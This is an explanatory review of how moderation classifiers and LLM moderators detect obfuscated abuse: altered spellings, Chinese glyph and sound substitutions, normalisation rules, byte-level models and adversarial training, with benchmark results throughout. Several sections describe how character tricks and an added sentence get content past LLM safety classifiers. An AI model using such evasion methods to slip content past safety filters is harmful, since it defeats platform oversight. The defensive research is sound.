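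A program wrote these alterations, and nobody checked how many readers could still understand them, so the test lacks the safeguard that NoisyHate had. GPT-4o also wrote a new sentence for each alteration, so the percentages do not compare versions of the same sentence. With 50 sentences per type, the difference between 20% and 22% is a single sentence. But the drop from 100% is far too large for these limitations to explain. For a few very common slurs, however, Shukla and colleagues found that AutoMod recognised every altered form except the reversed one. Twitch has evidently put more work into those words, whether by listing variants or by training on them, and the protection did not carry over to other words.

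AutoMod also blocked most of the harmless statements the researchers tested. Twitch's rules allow some sensitive words when a speaker clearly uses them in an empowering or affectionate way. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write positive or educational statements containing them, such as "ISIS is a terrorist organization and we should educate people on its impact". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at its middle setting and 98.5% at maximum. These are not false-positive rates for ordinary chat, because every statement contained a phrase that was likely to trigger the filter. But together with the spelling results, they show that AutoMod depends on recognising particular strings, since it blocks a listed word almost regardless of what the speaker means and usually misses the word when its spelling changes.

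Other commercial systems have a similar bias. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All five missed too much hate that relied on coded messages and flagged too many replies that argued against hate. The services frequently treated a group's name as evidence of hate speech, and writers who use coded language can leave that name out.

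### Which figures can be compared

The best available estimate is that a good commercial classifier misses about a third of abuse written in obfuscated spellings that people really use, and a standard BERT classifier misses somewhat under half. This estimate comes from one dataset and one threshold, and the other studies found both lower and higher rates.

| System | Tested | Source of the altered spellings | Missed, normal spelling | Missed, altered spelling |
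|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (identity attack) | December 2020 | Researchers (HateCheck) | 1.4% | 11–32% |
| Two BERT classifiers | By early 2021 | Researchers (HateCheck) | 9–11% | 30–62% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | By 2023 | Social media users (NoisyHate) | 18.6% | 32.8% |
| BERT | By 2023 | Social media users (NoisyHate) | not given | 44.3% |
| AutoMod, maximum setting | Winter 2024–25 | GPT-4o | 0% | 58–100% |

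Figures can reasonably be compared across a row, since each row concerns one kind of system in one study, but not down a column. Perspective missed 1.4% of the plainly spelled statements in HateCheck and 18.6% of such comments in NoisyHate, so the two tests differed greatly in difficulty even without altered spelling. The researchers also used different Perspective scores and, very probably, different versions of the model. These two results therefore cannot show whether the service got better or worse at handling altered spelling between 2020 and 2023.

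AutoMod's figures aren't comparable with Perspective's either. The test sentences contained words that AutoMod always caught in normal spelling, so its detection rate started at 100%. The test also measured whether AutoMod detected a word, while NoisyHate measured whether a detector recognised a toxic comment. AutoMod's overall miss rate of 78% doesn't show how much obfuscated abuse it misses, because most of the hate in that experiment contained no altered spelling.

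All of these results are for English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the HateCheck tests to ten languages, but its spelling tests differ between languages. It adapted them for Arabic and Mandarin because those languages don't use the Latin alphabet, and the Mandarin version has two fewer spelling tests than the others. If a classifier scored higher on spelling in Mandarin than in Spanish, the reason might be that the Mandarin alterations were easier.

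## Do large language models detect it better?

When researchers ran large language models and a trained classifier on the same altered posts, the language models scored higher, mostly because they were already better at the unaltered posts. Altered spelling still lowers their accuracy, and the loss ranges from almost nothing to about half of their correct decisions, depending on the model, the language and the prompt.

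Unlike a classifier, an LLM moderator can use the rest of the sentence to work out what "st\*pid" stands for, apply a written rule to the restored sentence and explain the result. A person can use the explanation to check whether the model understood the post, which they can't do with a score of 0.25.

### Models that read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two downloadable models built for this purpose. In one of OpenAI's examples, a video game forum writes a policy about posts that discuss cheating, a subject that a general toxicity classifier wouldn't cover. An operator worried about obfuscation could add to its policy that a disguised insult counts as an insult.

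OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Because reasoning is slow and expensive, the company uses smaller, faster classifiers in its own products to choose which content a similar internal model examines. A small classifier could therefore miss an altered post and never pass it to the model that might have detected it.

Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2% on a test OpenAI ran itself, in which a model had to apply several policies to each text and get every label right. OpenAI's announcement also covers two public datasets, but neither was built to test altered spelling, so the results don't show whether reasoning helps with obfuscated text.

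Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a smaller policy-reading model that labels a text in less than a fifth of a second. They trained it to interpret whatever policy it receives, since one platform may permit what another bans. Willner co-founded Zentropi, which develops the model. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) argues that even the most advanced general models tend to classify texts by their own safety training rather than the policy in the prompt.

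Willner's article also describes a system he built in about an hour to detect requests to undress real people in photographs. He says it handles euphemisms such as "reveal what's hidden", but he had tested it on only one set of examples, and he notes that the people making these requests were hardly trying to obfuscate them. Chakrabarti and colleagues are more cautious about language models in general, citing earlier research in which small changes to a prompt changed the decision and models were overconfident on text written to mislead them.

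### Chinese characters altered by shape

The largest of these tests is SinoGlyphBench, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026. It alters Chinese characters either by splitting them into their visible parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口, or by replacing those parts with similar-looking characters from another script, such as the Japanese カロ.

The researchers took 980 posts from three existing datasets and assigned each post one of four labels. "Hostile" posts attack a group, "abusive" posts attack individuals or nobody in particular, "benign" posts do neither, and "context-dependent" posts are too unclear to judge. The first two labels count as harmful. Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then classified the posts in their original and altered forms. Combining the posts with different alterations, prompts and models produced 176,916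 matched pairs.

Altering the text raised the models' miss rate by 6.1 percentage points and their false-positive rate by 4.7. Because both rates rose, moving a threshold would not reverse both increases. Of the decisions the models got right on the original text, only 75.7% stayed correct after alteration.

Models kept 77.3% of their correct decisions when only the decisive words changed, 81.6% when only the surrounding text changed, and 68.3% when both did. Changing both raised the miss rate by 12.5 points. The false-positive rate rose by 5.1 points when the decisive words changed and by 4.8 points when the surrounding words changed, so strange characters anywhere in a harmless post can apparently make a model more likely to flag it.

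Surprisingly, models lost almost a fifth of their correct decisions when every decisive word was still spelled normally, probably in part because many of the decisions were unstable to begin with. Combining the study's results for the four labels gives an overall accuracy of about 50% on the original posts and 45% on the altered ones. Losing 24.3% of the correct decisions would by itself have lowered accuracy by about 12 points, so wrong decisions that became right must have added back about 7 points.

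Language models can also give different answers to the same text. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent the same chatbot requests to five language models again, and between 4.8% and 8.6% of the decisions changed. The task and models differed from those in SinoGlyphBench, so these figures can't be subtracted directly from the losses there, but they suggest that altered characters did not cause all of those losses.

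The low accuracy on original posts also reflects how hard the four labels are to apply. Before the annotators reconciled their answers, their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models labelled 89.4% of benign posts correctly but only 29.6% of abusive ones. Calling an abusive post "hostile" counts as an error in this measure, although a platform might remove the post under either label. The miss and false-positive rates don't depend on that distinction, so they better reflect what a moderator would experience.

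### Warnings, images and differences between models

Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models that the text might be deliberately obfuscated. They tested this on a subset of 157 posts with as many opportunities to alter the decisive words as the surrounding ones. With the warning, the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after the text was altered rose from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters and from 76.2% to 77.6% for look-alikes from other scripts.

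Some models gained much more than these averages. The table shows the share of correct decisions that stayed correct when the alteration covered both the decisive words and the text around them.

| Model | Split characters, text | Look-alikes, text | Look-alikes, text with warning | Look-alikes, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% | 90.5% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
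| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 58.1% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% | 53.5% | 52.5% |

Splitting characters barely reduced the best model's correct decisions but cut the worst model's by nearly half. The warning helped GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini considerably, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with it. With only 157 posts, differences of a few points may be due to chance. An operator would still learn more from testing the model it plans to use than from the average of all twelve.

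In an additional experiment with two Intern models, the researchers added examples of altered characters to the warning, but this did not help more than the warning alone. When the alteration covered the whole post, the models kept 72.4% of their correct decisions on split characters with the examples added and 78.0% with only the warning.

The last column of the table shows the results when the models received a picture of the text. A Japanese symbol that looks like part of a Chinese character is a different token, but in a picture it is nearly the same shape. The ten models that accept images kept 80.7% of their correct decisions on look-alikes in pictures, compared with 76.2% for all twelve models on text. For split characters, the rate was lower for pictures (78.1%) than for text (83.6%). Showing split characters in a picture doesn't rejoin them, and the model may also misread the picture.

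The look-alikes were harder than the split characters for models to process as text, but they seem, if anything, easier for people. Annotators who compared the two styles preferred the look-alikes in 148 of 200 cases and the split characters in 20, and the look-alikes were also slightly easier to identify.

### Reading, recovery and judgment

To find out where the models went wrong, Wang and colleagues had each one copy the visible text, write out the intended message, summarise its meaning and then choose a label. They sorted the answers by the first step that failed. In 24.8% of answers the copy was wrong, in 12.0% the copy was close enough but the restored message was wrong, and in 32.8% both were acceptable but the label was wrong. The remaining 30.4% passed all three checks.

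The percentages depend on how closely the copied and restored texts must match the reference. With looser and stricter limits, reading errors ranged from 16.7% to 33.8%, recovery errors from 9.6% to 14.6% and judgment errors from 26.5% to 38.9%.

These categories do not measure how much damage the alteration caused at each step. The models gave the right label for about 45% of altered posts, but only 30.4% passed every check, so the models often reached the right label from an imperfect copy or restoration. Many of the judgment errors would probably remain even with perfect restoration, because the models also mislabelled about half of the original posts.

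### Chinese words replaced by sound

Many Chinese characters sound the same or nearly the same, so a writer can replace one with another. The sentence 大厦避风了 literally means "This building is sheltered from the wind", but it sounds similar to the Chinese for "This idiot has gone crazy". Unlike "st\*pid", it contains only normal characters in a normal order.

*ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this question, used a program to replace 30% of the characters in 4,582 Chinese sentences with sound-alikes. A second version replaced words with emoji. The researchers scored each system by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each type of sentence, offensive and inoffensive, and averages the two results. A perfect score is 1.

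| System | Original | Sound-alikes | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.300 | 0.003 | not tested |
| BERT classifier | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| GPT-4o, English instructions | 0.764 | 0.709 | 0.621 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese instructions | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

The word list failed almost completely. GPT-4o outscored the classifier in every column, but its lead shrank when the text contained sound-alikes. With Chinese instructions, the lead fell from 0.171 to 0.145. GPT-4o was therefore much better at the task than the classifier, but no more resistant to this alteration.

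Xiao and colleagues trained three smaller language models on the same data as the BERT classifier, which makes the comparison fairer. With Chinese instructions, these models scored between 0.666 and 0.669 on sound-alikes, which was 0.022 to 0.031 lower than on the original text. The classifier's score fell by 0.043. The models were a little more resistant to sound-alikes, but again, most of their advantage was already present on the original text.

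GPT-4o's explanations were sometimes wrong even when its label was right. In one offensive sentence, it misread an altered phrase as an abbreviation of "domestic violence" and described the abbreviation as disrespectful, though it also identified a real insult elsewhere in the sentence. This response counts as correct when only the label is scored, but a moderator who read the explanation would see the error.

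Guo, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Pronunciation* that a program's substitutions are simpler and more predictable than those people invent. For their dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, they collected 500 real comments from the Chinese social network RedNote, half of them offensive. All contain sound-alike spellings, which in the inoffensive comments usually come from wordplay or typing errors. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to test whether a model wrongly treats the spelling itself as a violation, which they could not do with NoisyHate because it has no permitted comments.

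| Model and prompt | Offensive comments missed | Inoffensive comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.4% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 62.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, given the pronunciation | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, told to reason step by step | 59.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, given the pronunciation | 42.0% | 15.6% |
| o3-mini, a reasoning model | 45.6% | 7.6% |

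The study's error counts show that o3-mini, which had the best F1 score (0.672), missed nearly half of the offensive comments, and GPT-4o missed more than half. GPT-4o rarely flagged inoffensive comments, so odd spelling alone was not enough for it to flag one. The study didn't report results for unobfuscated versions of the comments, so the models might have missed some of the offensive ones even in normal spelling.

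Telling a model to reason step by step made it miss more cases. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B both analysed the literal meaning of the sentence about the building in detail and concluded that it was an ordinary description, without considering how it sounded. For Qwen2.5-32B, the extra reasoning also reduced false positives, so the effect was similar to raising the threshold for flagging text. GPT-4o missed more cases without any such benefit.

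Giving the models each comment's pronunciation reduced the miss rate by about six percentage points for both models and only slightly increased false positives. The researchers converted each comment to pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese sounds in Latin letters, and put the pinyin in the prompt beside the original.

In Xiao and colleagues' tests, adding pinyin raised GPT-4o's score on sound-alikes from 0.727 to 0.741 with Chinese instructions and from 0.709 to 0.719 with English ones. These results don't support their conclusion that pinyin made every model worse. GPT-4o's score on the original sentences did fall, and the smaller models generally gained nothing or got worse. Together, the two studies suggest that pinyin helps sufficiently capable models with altered text but may distract them when the spelling is normal.

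### Altered letters in English requests

Li and colleagues obtained much milder results in October 2026, in a comparison that covered phishing emails and other security tasks as well as harmful requests to a chatbot. Their main subject was Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for questions its operator has set in advance and writes no text. The researchers work at Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory, and they mention no connection to TypeSafe AI in the paper.

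The chatbot test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless English requests, which were sent to Jev and five language models, including GPT-6 Astra. The six systems caught 79% to 89% of the harmful requests in normal spelling. Jev wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless requests, while the language models wrongly flagged 9% to 17%.

Simple character changes had little effect on Jev. Of the 79 harmful requests it had flagged, it missed about seven (9%) when letters were replaced with digits and none when they were replaced with look-alike letters. Each of the five language models missed some requests with look-alike letters, but the researchers found neither design more robust overall. An effect of a few percent on a language model would also be hard to detect, because 4.8% to 8.6% of decisions changed when the researchers repeated exactly the same request.

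Changing the wording had a much larger effect than changing the letters. Adding one sentence to requests that GPT-6 Astra had blocked got 56% of them past it, compared with 9% for Jev. The researchers point out that letting such a request through isn't necessarily a mistake, because the added sentence also made it less harmful.

The study included two purpose-built safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, but neither could answer the set of questions used for the chatbot requests, so the study doesn't show whether they handle altered requests better or worse than language models do. On phishing emails in normal spelling, Llama Guard 3 caught 52%, while the five language models caught between 61% and 81%. Adding one sentence to the otherwise unchanged emails made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of those it had caught. The same sentence made the language models miss between 0% and 28% of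 theirs.

### Why the results differ

The English requests were probably easier to classify than the Chinese posts. Jev blocked 79 harmful requests. It gave most of them the highest severity level, and only five were close to the threshold. When a request is well above the threshold, altered letters can weaken the evidence considerably without changing the decision. Models mislabelled many of the Chinese posts in SinoGlyphBench even in their original form, so a small change could easily change the decision.

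The kind of alteration matters at least as much as the language. Digits inside an English word produce an obvious non-word, which is a cue that the word needs decoding, while a Chinese sound-alike can leave a sentence that still makes sense. Guo and colleagues found this difference within Chinese. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.891 when Latin letters replaced the characters and 0.574 when other Chinese characters did.

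Part of the apparent difference between the two sound-alike tests comes from how the researchers calculated their scores. The best result in PCR-ToxiCN, 0.672, measures only how well the model identified offensive comments, so it isn't directly comparable to GPT-4o's 0.727 in ToxiCloakCN. GPT-4o's macro F1 on the real comments in PCR-ToxiCN is 0.68. That is still lower than its score on the program's substitutions in ToxiCloakCN, as Guo and colleagues would predict, though the two tests also use different sentences.

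SinoGlyphBench also took some of its posts from PCR-ToxiCN. The "original" versions of these posts already contained sound-alike spellings, and the researchers altered the characters further. The comparison for these posts therefore measures the effect of the second disguise and leaves out any drop in detection the first had already caused.

The language of the prompt can reduce accuracy more than the obfuscation does. In ToxiCloakCN, emoji lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.042 when the instructions were in Chinese. Switching the instructions to English lowered its score on the same emoji sentences by a further 0.133. A platform that applies a policy written in English to posts in other languages may therefore lose more accuracy from its prompt than from users' attempts to evade moderation.

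Some of the English results may also be milder because the models were newer. GPT-6 Astra is more recent than any model in the three Chinese tests, and none of these studies tested it on Chinese posts with altered characters.

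## Can obfuscated text be restored to normal spelling before it is classified?

Obfuscated text can often be restored to normal spelling if a rule already exists for the alteration. Normalisation changes the classifier's input without changing the classifier, so a model trained on "idiot" receives "idiot" even when the user typed "id10t". The rules take little compute, but they damage some ordinary text, and people who alter words by hand easily produce spellings that no rule covers.

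### One insult, step by step

Computers store each character as a number assigned by the Unicode standard. Two characters can look the same on screen but have different numbers, so software treats them as different letters. In the invented comment "You are an ｉ d d d 1 о t", the "ｉ" is a wide version from East Asian typesetting, and the "о" is Cyrillic.

| Step | The insult after the step | Change |
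|---|---|---|
| Original | ｉ d d d 1 о t | |
| 1. Compatibility form | i d d d 1 о t | Wide "ｉ" becomes a normal "i" |
| 2. Look-alike mapping | i d d d 1 o t | Cyrillic "о" becomes a Latin "o" |
| 3. Removal of spacing | iddd1ot | Single characters join up |
| 4. Collapse of repeats | id1ot | Three "d"s become one |
| 5. Numbers to letters | idiot | "1" becomes "i" |

Step 1 uses NFKC, a compatibility form from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026). It replaces variants of a character, such as wide, circled or superscript ones, with the plain character. It leaves unaccented English letters, ordinary digits and basic punctuation unchanged, so here it repairs only the "ｉ". It also turns "10²" into "102", and the Consortium warns that such forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

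Step 1 leaves the Cyrillic "о" unchanged because it is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. Step 2 therefore needs a separate table of look-alikes. The usual table comes from Unicode Technical Standard 39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Consortium, 2026), which helps software detect deceptive names, such as "paypal" written with two Cyrillic letters. The software separates accents from letters, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with the table's representative for its shape, and separates accents again. Two names are confusable if they produce the same result, called a skeleton.

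A skeleton is useful for comparing names, but it isn't meant for display and isn't always normal spelling. The table maps the digit 1 to the letter "l", so applying all of it to our comment would produce "idlot". We therefore leave I-shaped digits until step 5 in this example. The table would also replace some Cyrillic letters in ordinary Russian posts with Latin ones, which an operator can largely prevent by applying it only to words that mix alphabets. Deleting invisible characters can also change a word's meaning. In one Persian example from the standard, only an invisible character distinguishes "a letter" from "names of".

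The order of the first two steps also matters. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo counts about 6,565 characters in the look-alike table, 31 of which the table and the compatibility conversion change to different characters. Neither result is wrong, because the table and the conversion defined in *Unicode Normalization Forms* serve different purposes. The AI-text detector described in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) applies its own look-alike table before the compatibility conversion.

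For step 3, *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a normaliser that counts the punctuation marks inside a word, ignoring any at the ends. If there are enough, it replaces them with spaces and then joins runs of single characters. "I.d.i.o.t" becomes one word again, while "don't" stays as it is. Joining single characters can also merge separate words, turning "what a i d i o t" into "what aidiot".

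Step 4 needs a limit on which repeated letters it removes. Reducing every double letter to one turns "good" into "god", but acting only on runs of three or more leaves "iddiot" uncorrected.

The number table in step 5 follows *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for detecting toxic chat in games, which changes 1 to "i", 3 to "e", 4 to "a", 5 to "s" and 7 to "t". Writers also use 1 for "l", so this table turns "he11o" into "heiio". An asterisk is harder to restore because it doesn't resemble any letter. To restore words like "st\*pid", Bitton and colleagues compiled a list of toxic terms that users commonly censor. Their software looks for strings with the same length and the same first and last letters as a listed term, allowing punctuation in between. It can't restore a word missing from the list.

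The remaining safeguard is to set links and numbers aside before step 1 and put them back after step 5. Otherwise, "15 people" becomes "is people", and a link ending in "page17" becomes one ending in "pageit".

Even with that safeguard, the procedure damages "The A55 is closed again", a harmless comment about a road in north Wales. Steps 1 to 4 don't change it, but step 5 produces "The Ass is closed again". Protecting numbers that stand alone doesn't help, because "A55" contains a letter, and protecting every word with a digit in it would leave "id1ot" unrepaired. Ye and Le gave "a55" to their paid workers as an example of a spelling people use to get past filters. The road's name and the insult can be written with the same characters, so only the rest of the sentence can tell them apart.

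### How much the rules recover

Bitton and colleagues tested their normaliser on classifiers that developers had trained on hateful statements written to fool earlier versions. The table gives the results for the classifier with the most such training, which scored 80.3 out of 100 on the unaltered test set.

| Alteration, made by a program | Score on altered text | Score after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
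| Invisible characters inserted | 46.9 | 80.4 |
| Decorative fonts | 50.4 | 78.9 |
| Look-alike Unicode letters | 59.3 | 79.1 |
| Punctuation inserted | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| Spaces inserted | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Typing errors | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Recovery is almost complete when each altered character has only one correct replacement. Inserted spaces and punctuation are harder to undo because the software has to guess where words begin and end. The normaliser had no rules for the alterations in the last two rows, and it made the results there neither better nor worse.

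The researchers then asked members of a cybersecurity team to alter hateful texts by hand. Halfway through the session, participants received the normaliser's code and tried to evade the normaliser. On the resulting 98 texts, normalisation raised the average score of five classifiers only from 39.5 to 41.3. Many of the alterations were typing errors or substituted symbols, so the normaliser failed mostly because it lacked rules for some common tricks.

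An engineer can add such a rule by writing one function, without retraining the classifier. The whole normaliser handled about 77 texts per second on a server processor. Bitton and colleagues limited it to string manipulation because methods that required knowledge of words would have taken too much computation.

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) reports a more recent test in Polish. Baszta is a safety classifier from the company Billennium that makes a separate decision for each of five categories, including hate, crime and self-harm. Its normaliser replaces look-alike letters, repairs spacing, collapses repeated characters and changes numbers used as letters back to letters, while leaving links, email addresses and ordinary numbers unchanged. The researchers altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways. They measured the macro score (the F1 score averaged over the five categories)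 and the share of decisions that changed when the prompts were altered. The macro score on the unaltered prompts was 0.496.

| Alteration | Macro score | After normalisation | Decisions changed | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Numbers for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
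| Polish accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Normalisation recovered 6.9 points of macro score on average, about three-quarters of the loss caused by the alterations. Repeated characters lowered the score most and were among the easiest alterations to undo. The normaliser is designed not to restore missing accents, because that would require guessing which letters had them, and the classifier performed well without them. When several alterations occurred together, more than half of the decisions they had changed were still different after normalisation.

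Górski and colleagues call this a "partly closed loop", because their procedure reverses alterations they had applied themselves. They had also trained the classifier on three of the six types of alteration. The results show that the rules work on the alterations they target, but not how well they would work against someone trying to evade them. Every prompt in the set was harmful, so the test also couldn't measure how many permitted texts the normaliser would cause the classifier to flag by mistake.

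An operator also has to decide whether to normalise the training data. The first version of the detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* was trained on normalised text, but its developers found that this removed the altered examples the model could have learned from. They now train on the raw text and normalise only when the finished model is in use. Their evidence concerns AI-written text, though the same problem could arise with abusive text.

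### Why no spelling corrector wins

A rule changes characters without checking the result against a list of words. A spelling corrector compares an unfamiliar string with known words, so it can restore "stupd" to "stupid" even though nothing in the string marks the missing letter. Ye and Le tried four correctors on NoisyHate, their set of comments containing altered spellings from social media, and measured the share of altered words that each one restored.

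| Type of alteration | Google | Bing | pyspellchecker | NeuSpell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated characters | 0.698 | 0.406 | 0.544 | 0.294 |
| Dropped characters | 0.751 | 0.533 | 0.480 | 0.550 |
| Digits or symbols | 0.322 | 0.426 | 0.809 | 0.448 |
| Mixed capitals | 0.934 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.867 |
| Capitals that pick out a word | 0.954 | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.931 |
| Overall | 0.755 | 0.633 | 0.728 | 0.583 |

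Google's "Did you mean" search suggestions performed best overall but worst on words containing digits and symbols, restoring fewer than a third of them. The free program pyspellchecker restored 80.9% of these words. It looks for dictionary words within a fixed number of letter changes and picks the likeliest, based on how common each word is and how probable the typing error is. "5tupid" is one change away from "stupid", whereas "stuppppid" is three away, which probably explains why the program did much worse on repeated characters.

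Ye and Le suggest that pyspellchecker also succeeds because it always offers its best guess, while the other tools make no correction when their confidence is low. Guessing helps in this test because every sentence contains an altered word. The researchers had also removed comments with non-standard English from their source data, so the test contains little slang that a corrector could damage. On a live platform, a program that always guesses could also wrongly change surnames and dialect words, perhaps into insults.

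The overall ranking depends heavily on the mix of alterations. All four tools handled capitals well, partly because Ye and Le converted the corrected words to lower case before checking them. On the three types that add, drop or replace characters, Google has a simple average of 0.59 and pyspellchecker 0.61, the reverse of their overall order. An operator could use rules to change digits back to letters and collapse repeated characters before running a corrector, but Ye and Le didn't test combinations. They also didn't run the toxicity detectors on the corrected sentences, so the table doesn't show how many more toxic comments a platform would catch.

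Correctly restoring a word's normal spelling can remove the offence. In "democRATs", the capitals make the word an insult by highlighting "RAT", and converting it to lower case leaves only the name of a political party's supporters. Ye and Le acknowledge that this step may make some words less toxic.

### Models that read characters, bytes or pictures

Another option is to change how the model divides text, so that an altered letter doesn't break a word into unfamiliar tokens. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built by Jigsaw that processes text as bytes, the units in which computers store it. An unaccented English letter or an asterisk takes one byte, so "stupid" and "st\*pid" differ in only one of six bytes.

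The model has no fixed vocabulary. At each position in the text, it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and gives each block a weight. It then combines them into one vector:

*x̂ᵢ* = Σ *P*(*b*, *i*) · *X*(*b*, *i*)

Here *X*(*b*, *i*) is the vector for the block of size *b* at position *i*, *P*(*b*, *i*) is its weight, and the four weights add up to 1. Because the model learns how to set the weights during training, it can group letters differently in different words.

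To test the byte-level model, the researchers replaced up to half of the letters in a set of English comments with substitutes from a handmade list. They compared it with the existing Perspective model, a BERT model and mT5, a multilingual model that uses tokens. The byte-level model did best whenever any letters were replaced, although every model got worse as more were replaced.

After further training on comments with 30% of their letters altered, the byte-level model regained its original AUC of 86.0%. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. The mT5 model reached 84.5%, 2.1 points below its original result. Besides reading bytes, the byte-level model probably benefited from training on a private collection of online comments that mT5 hadn't seen. But the BERT model had also learned from that collection, and it still did worse than the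 byte-level model on altered text without the further training.

Processing text as bytes takes more computation because the input is longer. A word that a tokeniser treats as one token may be six or more bytes, and attention compares each position with all the others. Jigsaw's model reduces the computation by halving the sequence length early on. It also drops the part of the network that generates text, which a classifier doesn't need.

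| Version of the byte-level model | Size (parameters) | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Standard byte-level model | 200 million | 18.3 |
| With learned blocks and a shorter sequence | 134 million | 26.5 |
| Also without the text generator | 102 million | 32.9 |
| Larger version, used in the live service | 268 million | 15.0 |

Training speed is only a rough guide to the cost of classifying posts. In the live service, the larger version typically took about 200 milliseconds per request, while the smaller one took 45 milliseconds in a load test at 1,000 requests per second on one specialised chip. The table contains no token-based model of the same size, so it doesn't show how much an operator would save by keeping a token-based model.

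Jigsaw launched the larger version in December 2021 for ten new languages and left the existing ones, including English, on their older models. The improvement Ye and Le found in Perspective's English scores in 2022 may therefore be unrelated to reading bytes.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) proposes a compromise that needs less computation. The model keeps its ordinary tokens but adds spelling information from each token's first 16 bytes to that token's vector. The input doesn't get longer, and the model needs only 256 additional vectors, one for each possible byte. The method improved language models with 40 million to 800 million parameters, but better language modelling doesn't guarantee better detection of altered insults.

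Robust encodings, which Bitton and colleagues mention as related work, change the input instead. They give a word and its likely misspellings the same code, so the classifier receives identical input for "stupid" and "stupd". Developers can train the encoding once and use it with several models. But real words with similar spellings may also share a code, and the classifier then can't distinguish them.

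None of these methods recognises that two letters look alike. A Cyrillic "о" shares no bytes with a Latin "o", so a byte-level model has to learn the connection from examples. A model that receives text as an image can use the shape directly, but the operator has to render every post and run a model that accepts images. In SinoGlyphBench, images helped models with look-alike Chinese characters but not with characters split into parts.

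### When every word is already spelled correctly

The name "dinner party", which the anti-vaccination groups adopted, would pass through every step of the procedure unchanged. A spelling corrector would leave both words alone because they are in its dictionary. A byte-level model would process the letters correctly, but nothing in the spelling links the name to vaccines.

Spelling rules can't supply the meaning of a community's slang, and on some platforms this limits normalisation more than gaps in the rules do. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) studied abuse in online communities for otome games, story-based romance games made mainly for women. Of the toxic passages from the Chinese social network Weibo, 26.49% used slang or memes specific to the community, and only 5.03% used sound-alike or look-alike substitutions. For the slang, the study proposes a list of about 320 Chinese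 and 85 English toxic terms missing from standard word lists. Such a list records what the terms mean to the community. Software would collect frequent new words each week, a language model would judge them in context, and people would review the results.

For sound-alikes, the same study suggests converting posts to pinyin and matching them against known vulgar terms. This could expose the insult hidden in 大厦避风了, which literally says a building is sheltered from the wind. But the sentence would also match when someone really was describing a building.

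## What does adversarial training improve, and where does it stop?

Adversarial training makes a classifier better at recognising the kinds of alteration it has trained on, often cutting the miss rate by more than half, but it helps much less with other kinds. Unlike normalisation, it changes the classifier itself, by training it on altered texts that it currently gets wrong.

### Training on the worst version of each text

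Ordinary training adjusts a model until its average error on the training texts is low. Adversarial training tries to make the average error low even when each text appears in its most damaging version:

minimise over *θ*: (1/*n*) Σᵢ max { *L*(*f*(*x′*; *θ*), *yᵢ*) : *x′* ∈ *S*(*xᵢ*) }

Here *θ* are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. There are *n* training texts, and *yᵢ* is the correct label for text *xᵢ*. *S*(*xᵢ*) is the set of altered versions of *xᵢ* that the developer wants the model to withstand, such as every version with at most two changed characters, and *x′* is one of those versions. *f*(*x′*; *θ*) is the model's score for *x′*, and the loss *L* measures how far that score is from the correct label. The maximum is the largest loss among the altered versions of each text. Training changes *θ* to lower the average of these largest losses.

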